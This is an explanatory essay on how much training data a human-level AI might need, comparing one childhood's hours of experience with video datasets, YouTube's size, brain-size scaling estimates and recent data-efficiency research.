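But the skill is narrow. Recognising a single object in an empty room is much easier than finding a cup on a crowded table, which is still hard for models trained on children's video. Unlike the model, the chick also had to work out without any help that the object was worth following, and evolution supplied that goal. The experiment suggests that evolution need not supply much knowledge of how objects look from different sides. It doesn't show how much data a machine would need to learn language or planning without human tendencies.

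### What different lives have in common

A machine could learn as efficiently as a person and still lack knowledge that a single life doesn't provide. How much this matters depends on what the machine has to learn. Every child sees that near objects hide far ones, but only a child who grows up somewhere like a fishing village is likely to learn how to mend a net.

Han, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Lives, Shared World*, tested the part that lives share. They trained 20 vision models from scratch, each on video recorded from one person's point of view:

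| Recordings | Number of "lives" | Video for each |
|---|---|---|
| People in their own kitchens | 8 | About 4 hours on average |
| Walks through different cities | 8 | About 1 hour |
| People going about their usual week | 4 | 30 to 38 hours |

The training used pairs of frames that show the same place from different positions. The program hid most of one frame, and the model had to fill in the hidden part using the other frame. Doing this well requires predicting how the view changes as the camera moves. If the camera moves left, for example, a nearby chair shifts further across the picture than the wall behind it.

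Han and colleagues then checked whether models trained on different lives had learned to match up pictures in the same way. They divided two pictures of the same scene into small patches. For each patch in the first picture, they found the patches in the second that a model gave the most attention. The score is the average share of these patches that two models have in common, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

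They compared each model with one trained on a wide variety of real and computer-generated scenes. Strong agreement appeared after about 30 minutes of video for the city walks, an hour for the week-long recordings and two hours for the kitchens. The paper's conclusion gives the range as 30 to 60 minutes, which leaves out the kitchens. Either way, this is less experience than a young child gets in a morning.

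Models trained on similar places agreed most. The kitchen models formed one group and the city models another, so what a model learned also depended on the particular life it was trained on.

To test whether any long video would work, Han and colleagues trained models on a screen recording of a software tutorial, footage from fixed cameras pointed at a room and a street, and a recording of the video game Minecraft. These models showed almost no agreement with the comparison model. They conclude that a person's moving point of view is essential. That conclusion is too strong, because the highest agreement came from a model trained on Kinetics, a collection of ten-second web clips of people doing things, many filmed by someone other than the person shown. Changing views of real scenes seem to matter more than whether the camera is on someone's head.

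Han and colleagues also compared single lives with varied Kinetics clips of the same total length. With less than half an hour of video, the varied clips often gave better results. At 30 hours, the week-long lives nearly matched or slightly beat the clips at judging distances in indoor photographs and at matching points between two pictures of the same scene. The clips kept a clear advantage at measuring distances in a wider range of indoor spaces. The whole Kinetics collection, about 850 hours, did better than any single life.

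So the match isn't complete, even for geometry. Ten-second clips may also be a weak comparison, since they give a model little chance to see the same place from very different positions. The distance tests also required training a small extra network on labelled examples. Still, 38 hours is only about three and a half days of a young child's waking life, and one person's week was almost as useful as clips from thousands of places. A whole childhood is very likely long enough to learn the basic geometry of space.

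Geometry is a favourable case because the same few rules apply everywhere. It resembles the coin of unknown bias discussed earlier, where a modest sample was enough to learn most of what there was to know. Knowledge of people, places and things is more like the chain, where longer stretches kept revealing new connections. In any kitchen, a model can learn how a kettle's outline changes as it turns, but it can't learn what a stethoscope is for in a home without one. Han and colleagues leave learning such meanings to future work, and they didn't test skills, which would require a model to act.

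### Culture and other people's lives

People acquire much of their knowledge from other people's lives. A medical student can read in one afternoon about the side effects of a drug that doctors discovered by treating thousands of patients. A count of her sensory data includes the few hundred kilobytes of text she read, but not what the doctors saw and heard while treating those patients.

"One life of data" is an ambiguous amount. A child alone on an island and a child at school might receive the same number of bytes, but only the child at school receives what millions of other people have learned. Zador suggests in lecture slides that animals learn about as well as people do, and that people have better priors because culture passes them on. If he is right, some of the human advantage that seems to come from a better brain comes from starting with other people's conclusions.

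Culture also helps to explain why intelligence like ours took so long to produce a technological civilisation. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that early humans had little reason to share ideas or to listen for them, because each was of little use without the other. AI developers don't have this problem, because they can give a machine humanity's accumulated writing at the start.

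Text doesn't contain everything, though. An experienced baker can tell by touch when dough is ready and may never have written down how. Someone who wants a machine to have many such skills might need to record the people who practise them.

One proposal would have volunteers wear cameras during all their waking hours for several years. If 1,000 people recorded 14 hours a day for five years, they would produce 25.6 million hours of video, or about 290 childhoods' worth. The proposer puts the cost at under $2 million, or under 8 cents an hour. The aim is a model that predicts what a particular person will do next, given everything that person has experienced so far. The proposer hopes that such a model would think more like a human than one trained on text, and that it might preserve something of the volunteers after they die.

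The collection would be nearly twice as large as the open video collection that Hochlehnert and colleagues describe, and all of it would be filmed from a first-person point of view. The proposer acknowledges that it would record actions but not the thoughts behind them. One reader objected that most of the footage would contain so little information that a written description could replace it. That may be true of an evening on the sofa, but a description of kneading dough would lose the detail that makes the recording useful. Volunteers would also film many people who hadn't agreed to take part.

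Even 1,000 lives would leave large gaps. If one person in 100,000 practises a certain trade, a random group of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including anyone who does. Choosing volunteers by occupation would help far more than recording the same people for longer. But recording an experienced surgeon for five years would show her skill and very little of how she acquired it.

How much data a machine needs depends on whether it should already have every skill or be able to learn new ones. Someone who has never repaired a boiler or flown a plane still has general intelligence, since she could learn to do either. By that standard, the data from one life, plus access to what others have written, may be enough. A company that wants a single model to do the work of every profession on its first day, which no person can do, would need data from many people.

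It would also need a way to combine that data. In a comment on *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes imagines ten copies of a trained model that each spend an hour on something different, such as reading about trucks, watching a programme about baking or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asks whether anyone could then merge the copies into one model that had learned everything as well as if it had done the ten things in turn. In his article he assumes that the brain's way of learning doesn't allow this.

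Developers of today's large models avoid the difficulty by mixing data from millions of people in one training run. A machine that learned from experience in order, as a child does, might need less data for each skill but have to process a thousand lives one after another. Watching the volunteers' recordings at normal speed for 14 waking hours a day would take 5,000 years.

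## Turning the estimate into a figure for training data

Two more multiplications turn the waking hours of one childhood into an amount of training data for a machine:

**hours needed = hours in one childhood × how much less efficient the machine is × number of lives to cover**

One childhood is 88,000 hours. The efficiency factor is 1 for a machine that learns as much from an hour of experience as a child does, and 10 for one that needs ten hours to learn the same amount. The number of lives depends on whether the machine should know many trades from the start or be able to learn one when it needs to, as a person can.

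| The machine | Efficiency factor | Lives | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns like a child and can pick up a trade later | 1 | 1 | 88,000 |
| Learns like a child and already knows a thousand occupations | 1 | 1,000 | 88 million |
| Learns from experience as inefficiently as language models seem to learn from text | 100,000 | 1 | 8.8 billion, or about 10¹⁰ |

The figure of 88 million hours includes a separate childhood for every occupation. This is wasteful because a nurse and a welder both learned many of the same things as children, such as how to talk, count and carry a full cup. If the machine instead went through one childhood and then 10,000 hours of each occupation (about five years of full-time work), it would need only about 10 million hours.

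The 88,000 hours of experience include touching things and getting answers from people. Nobody knows how many hours of video could replace that experience.

### Why the text ratio may not apply to video

The earlier ratio of 100,000 between a model's words and a person's measures how much text developers used, which may be far more than a model needed to match a person at any particular skill. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to the essay *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021). That is about 1,700 times as many words as an average 18-year-old has heard. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the ratio is 190,000. The ratio grew about a hundredfold because developers had more computing power and more text and used both to make better models, not because models became worse at learning.

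The text also comes from millions of writers, including nurses and welders, so it already covers many occupations. Multiplying by 100,000 for inefficiency and then by 1,000 for occupations would give 8.8 trillion hours, but it would count some of that breadth twice.

Comparisons that involve vision give very different ratios, as the studies and estimates discussed earlier show:

| Comparison | Machine's data ÷ animal's or person's | Applied to one childhood |
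|---|---|---|
| Chicks and vision models recognising one object | About 1 | 88,000 hours |
| Teenagers and the SWAG model recognising distorted pictures | 10 to 30 | 0.9 to 2.6 million hours |
| Teenagers and self-driving cars, by Patel's estimate | At least 1,000 to 10,000 | 88 to 880 million hours |
| 18-year-olds and language models, in words | 24,000 to 260,000 | 2 to 23 billion hours |

None of these comparisons covers general intelligence, and there is no good reason to use the ratio in the last row for a machine that learns from video, even though it is the one people know best.

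The ratio also depends on how reliable the machine has to be. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak points out that a model that is right 95% of the time can still go wrong in a conversation of 20 steps. If every step has to be right, it will succeed only 36% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, it will succeed 82% of the time, but it has to make a fifth as many errors. If errors fell with more data as slowly as the data term in the Chinchilla formula does, that would take about 300 times as much data. The formula describes text prediction, so 300 is only an illustration, but it shows that a small change in the required accuracy can affect the estimate more than everything known about the child.

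### How much video exists

YouTube is the obvious place to look for billions of hours of video. One forum commenter, estimating how much speech developers could extract from it, put the total at 200 billion minutes, or 3.3 billion hours. The commenter assumed uploads of 50 hours of video a minute for 15 years, which comes to only 24 billion minutes. A rate of 500 hours a minute would give roughly the commenter's total, so the commenter probably left out a zero.

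Digiday's *As YouTube turns 20, here are the numbers you need to know* (2025) gives YouTube's upload rate as 500 hours of video a minute and attributes the figure to the company. The figure may be old, because *YouTube statistics*, a page on the marketing site Elite Content Marketer, says YouTube last stated it in February 2023. YouTube now reports the number of videos uploaded instead, which is over 20 million a day. Those videos would have to average about 2.2 minutes to add up to 500 hours a minute. That is plausible, because more than 90% of new uploads are Shorts, YouTube's short-video format.

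The best current figure for the total comes from the research firm Omdia, which estimated from a sample of videos that YouTube had 29 billion videos at the end of 2025, with a combined length of 280,000 years (Cyprus Mail, *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026*, 2026). That is about 2.5 billion hours, or 28,000 childhoods.

Academic researchers have independently estimated the number of videos. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier, and the researchers search for random identifiers to see how often one belongs to a video. YouTube's search ignores capitalisation, so each search tries many identifiers at once. *How big is YouTube?* (Zuckerman, 2023) puts this at roughly 32,000 identifiers per search, with a video found about once in every 50,000 searches. Zuckerman's team estimated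 that YouTube had 13.3 billion videos in December 2023. To reach Omdia's 29 billion two years later, it had to gain about 21 million a day, which is close to YouTube's own figure.

The number of videos is therefore fairly reliable, but the number of hours is less certain because it also depends on the average video length, which is about five minutes according to Omdia's figures.

On these figures, 88 million hours is less than 4% of the video on YouTube, and 8.8 billion hours is about three and a half times all of it. YouTube grows by 500 hours a minute, or 263 million hours a year, so it would take another 24 years to reach 8.8 billion. But the text ratio is too uncertain to conclude that a machine would run out of video. At the low end of the ratio's range, 24,000, a machine would need 2.1 billion hours, slightly less than YouTube already has.

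A dataset can have enough hours of video and still lack the right kind. A short clip of someone icing a cake leaves out the failed attempts they learned from, and most YouTube videos aren't filmed from the point of view of the person doing the work. The smallest requirement in the table is the hardest to meet exactly, because nobody has recorded 88,000 hours of one childhood. The Princeton recordings include at most 7,239 hours of any one child, filmed by cameras on the walls.

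Developers also need access to the data. Omdia analyst Daoud Jackson told Cyprus Mail that YouTube videos are the main source of the video data Google uses to train Gemini. Other developers can't assume they will have the same access to those videos.

### Working back from the size of the brain

Some people base the estimate on the size of the brain instead of the child's experience. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter, the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the earlier figure of 2 quadrillion tokens.

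*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla study, found by three methods that model size and training data should grow in about equal proportion as the computing budget grows. Developers depart from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter whenever something other than training compute matters, as Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. A small model takes less compute to run, so developers may train it on 2,000 tokens per parameter. Kim and colleagues instead trained models with about seven parameters for every token.

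| Reason for the ratio | Tokens per parameter | Tokens for 100 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data, plentiful computation | 0.14 | 14 trillion |
| Cheapest training for a given quality | 20 | 2 quadrillion |
| Cheap use after training | 2,000 | 200 quadrillion |

The smallest total is less than half of V4-Pro's training set, and the largest is 14,000 times the smallest. A model trained on fewer tokens per parameter would perform worse, but the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how much worse is acceptable.

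The best ratio also changes with the data and the design. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites evidence that better data calls for fewer tokens per parameter. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) cites a study of simple, fully connected networks in which the best model size grew as the computing budget to the power 0.35. Computation is roughly proportional to model size times data, so the data had to grow as the budget to the power 0.65. Making such a network ten times larger would therefore call for about 72 times as much data, rather than ten times as much. Nobody knows which of these patterns, if any, a brain-like design would follow.

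*Fermi estimate of future training runs* starts from the brain's computation instead of its synapses, using a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. At ten operations per parameter, a model that did one second of the brain's work in a single step would need 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters. The paper roughly doubles this because practical training doesn't get the best possible performance from a model. It then uses a 2020 scaling law to estimate that training the model would take between 10¹² and 10²⁶ data points.

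If each data point were a second of experience, the bottom of that range would be about 3,200 childhoods and the top about 3 × 10¹⁷. Uncertainty about the brain explains at most four of the 14 orders of magnitude. The rest comes from the task, because a model that gets feedback on every word needs far fewer examples than one that gets feedback only at the end of a long project. The writer intended these figures as upper limits and noted that they didn't take Chinchilla into account.

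### Synapses, seconds and capacity

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016) that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but people live for only about 10⁹ seconds, so we have many more parameters than data. Someone might conclude that one life can't provide enough data to train a brain.

Hinton concluded instead that the brain must learn mostly without labels. If a person received one label a second, such as a parent saying "dog", each label would have to settle 100,000 synapses. He argued that perception can supply about 10⁵ constraints a second, which over 10⁹ seconds makes 10¹⁴, or one for each synapse. The figure of 10⁵ is only a rough guess.

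A learner may not need one constraint per parameter. In an interview published by AIhub, Hinton counted each fixation of the eyes as a training example. A person makes perhaps 10 billion in a lifetime, or one for every 10,000 synapses. He then applied a similar ratio to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which gave a network of about half a billion parameters. He said such a network works because it soon makes no errors on the training data and stops changing. MNIST is a simple task, but the example shows that a network can learn well from far fewer examples than it has parameters. Dividing synapses by seconds therefore doesn't give a minimum amount of data.

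Another forum argument is that successful networks, living or artificial, can store about as much information as they receive. By its estimates, an adult brain can store about 10¹⁵ bits and has received about 10¹⁶ bits through the eyes by age 30. Chinchilla's parameters can store about 2 × 10¹² bits, and its training text contained about 10¹³ bits. In both cases the data is five to ten times the capacity.

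The agreement depends heavily on where one measures, and also on age. The optic nerves carry the 10¹⁶ bits by age 30, but the light receptors could have taken in nearly 6 × 10¹⁷ bits by then, almost 600 times the brain's supposed capacity. At LeCun's later rate, a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bits, a tenth as much as the 30-year-old, with a brain of roughly similar capacity.

Chinchilla fits the pattern partly because its developers chose the amount of text to make good use of their computing budget. A model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio, could still be very successful. Using the rule to estimate how much data a brain-sized machine needs is circular, because the brain is one of the examples the rule is based on.

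### Whether better algorithms would remove the problem

All these methods assume some level of learning efficiency, and future machines may learn far more efficiently than current ones. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that AI systems will become good enough at AI research to improve their own software faster and faster. One result would be a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person, or fewer.

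Developers could then collect the remaining data quickly. If 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens, Forethought calculates that four months would yield 300 years of experience per job. At 40 hours a week, that is nearly 700,000 hours for each occupation. Covering a thousand occupations would take a million volunteers and produce nearly 700 million hours, less than a third of the total length of YouTube's videos.

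Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed on computer tasks could still work in a hospital or on a building site, because the algorithm is distinct from any network trained with it. The AlphaZero algorithm, for example, could learn either chess or Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Engineers developed the transformer for text and then found that it also worked for images, sound and robots. People can learn string theory even though human learning evolved long before the theory existed.

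This is a good reason not to treat the factor of 100,000 as permanent, and people are proof that much more efficient learning is possible. The argument's weakness is that developers must first use today's data-intensive methods to build an AI that is good at research. Forethought concedes that this could cause a significant delay. There is plenty of computer code to train on but much less data showing good research judgment, and what models learn through reinforcement learning still seems to transfer poorly to other tasks.

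There is also no clear trend in sample efficiency to extrapolate. Forethought relies on past improvements in training efficiency, but researchers usually measure these as savings in computation, and better data may account for many of them. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language model training has become.

An AI that invents a new technique also has no tutorials or programs to learn it from, whereas today's models had a huge number of them for transformers. The AI would have to write its own, or already be a much better learner. Forethought expects such obstacles to slow the process by less than a factor of two, though it hasn't measured this.

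The recordings would also miss parts of any project longer than four months, because 300 years collected from 1,000 people comes to less than four months each. Recordings of a farmer from March to June, for example, would not include the harvest.

### Measured gains from fixed data

Researchers have started to measure what better training can do when data is fixed and computation is plentiful. This matters in practice because, by estimates that Kim and colleagues cite, web text grows by 3% a year while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples.

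The simplest approach is to train on the same data more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which up to four passes were almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes soon shrank. The same paper describes Slowrun, a benchmark that gives everyone the same 100 million tokens and almost unlimited computation.

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens, the same as Patel's figure for the language a person takes in by adulthood. With standard settings, models that were too large or reread the data too often began to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training. For the largest models, the best weight decay was over 30 times the usual value.

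The researchers also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each did better than their estimate for a single, infinitely large model. Using both larger models and more of them gave the best result, and the researchers estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. They got that figure by extrapolating to unlimited computation, so nobody has trained the model it describes.

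In a separate test on mathematical text, a group of models trained on 4 billion tokens did better than the usual method did with 73 billion, a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency by the paper's calculation. But these models had already been trained on other text, so the gain applies only to the additional training.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on both ordinary text and copies with some of the tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorised details. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data.

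Xu and colleagues also found that the Chinchilla formula fits poorly under these conditions. In the formula, a shortage of data harms models of every size equally, but in their experiments it harmed larger models more. The earlier calculation that an infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less data relies on that formula, so it probably overstates the reduction for models trained repeatedly on a small dataset.

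A fivefold gain is large for a change in training methods, but closing a 100,000-fold gap would take seven such gains, each multiplying the last. If the same gain applied to video, it would cut 8.8 billion hours to 1.7 billion, less than YouTube already holds. Kim and colleagues tested only text, so applying their result to video is another guess.

### Checking an estimate

Anyone who meets a new figure for the data that general intelligence requires can check five things.

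| Question | How much the answer can change the figure |
|---|---|
| Where did the writer measure the data? | 100 million times, between the light receptors and behaviour |
| Does the total include sleep? | 1.8 times by age 18 |
| How far did the writer compress the data, and is the machine's data in the same form? | 130 to 650 times, between raw and ordinary compressed video |
| What must the machine be able to do, and how reliably? | 1,000 times, between one life and a thousand occupations |
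| How efficiently does the machine learn? | 100,000 times, if the text ratio applies |

A petabyte is a reasonable estimate of the data a 30-year-old's optic nerves have carried to the brain during waking hours, but it doesn't follow that a human-level AI needs a petabyte of video. Ordinary compressed video uses fewer bits a second than the optic nerves carry, so a petabyte of it would last between 440,000 and 2.2 million hours, three to 14 times as long as the person has been awake. Using the person's total as the AI's requirement also means assuming that the machine learns as well as a person. The term "human-level" is ambiguous too, since it could mean being able to learn a job or already knowing how to do it.
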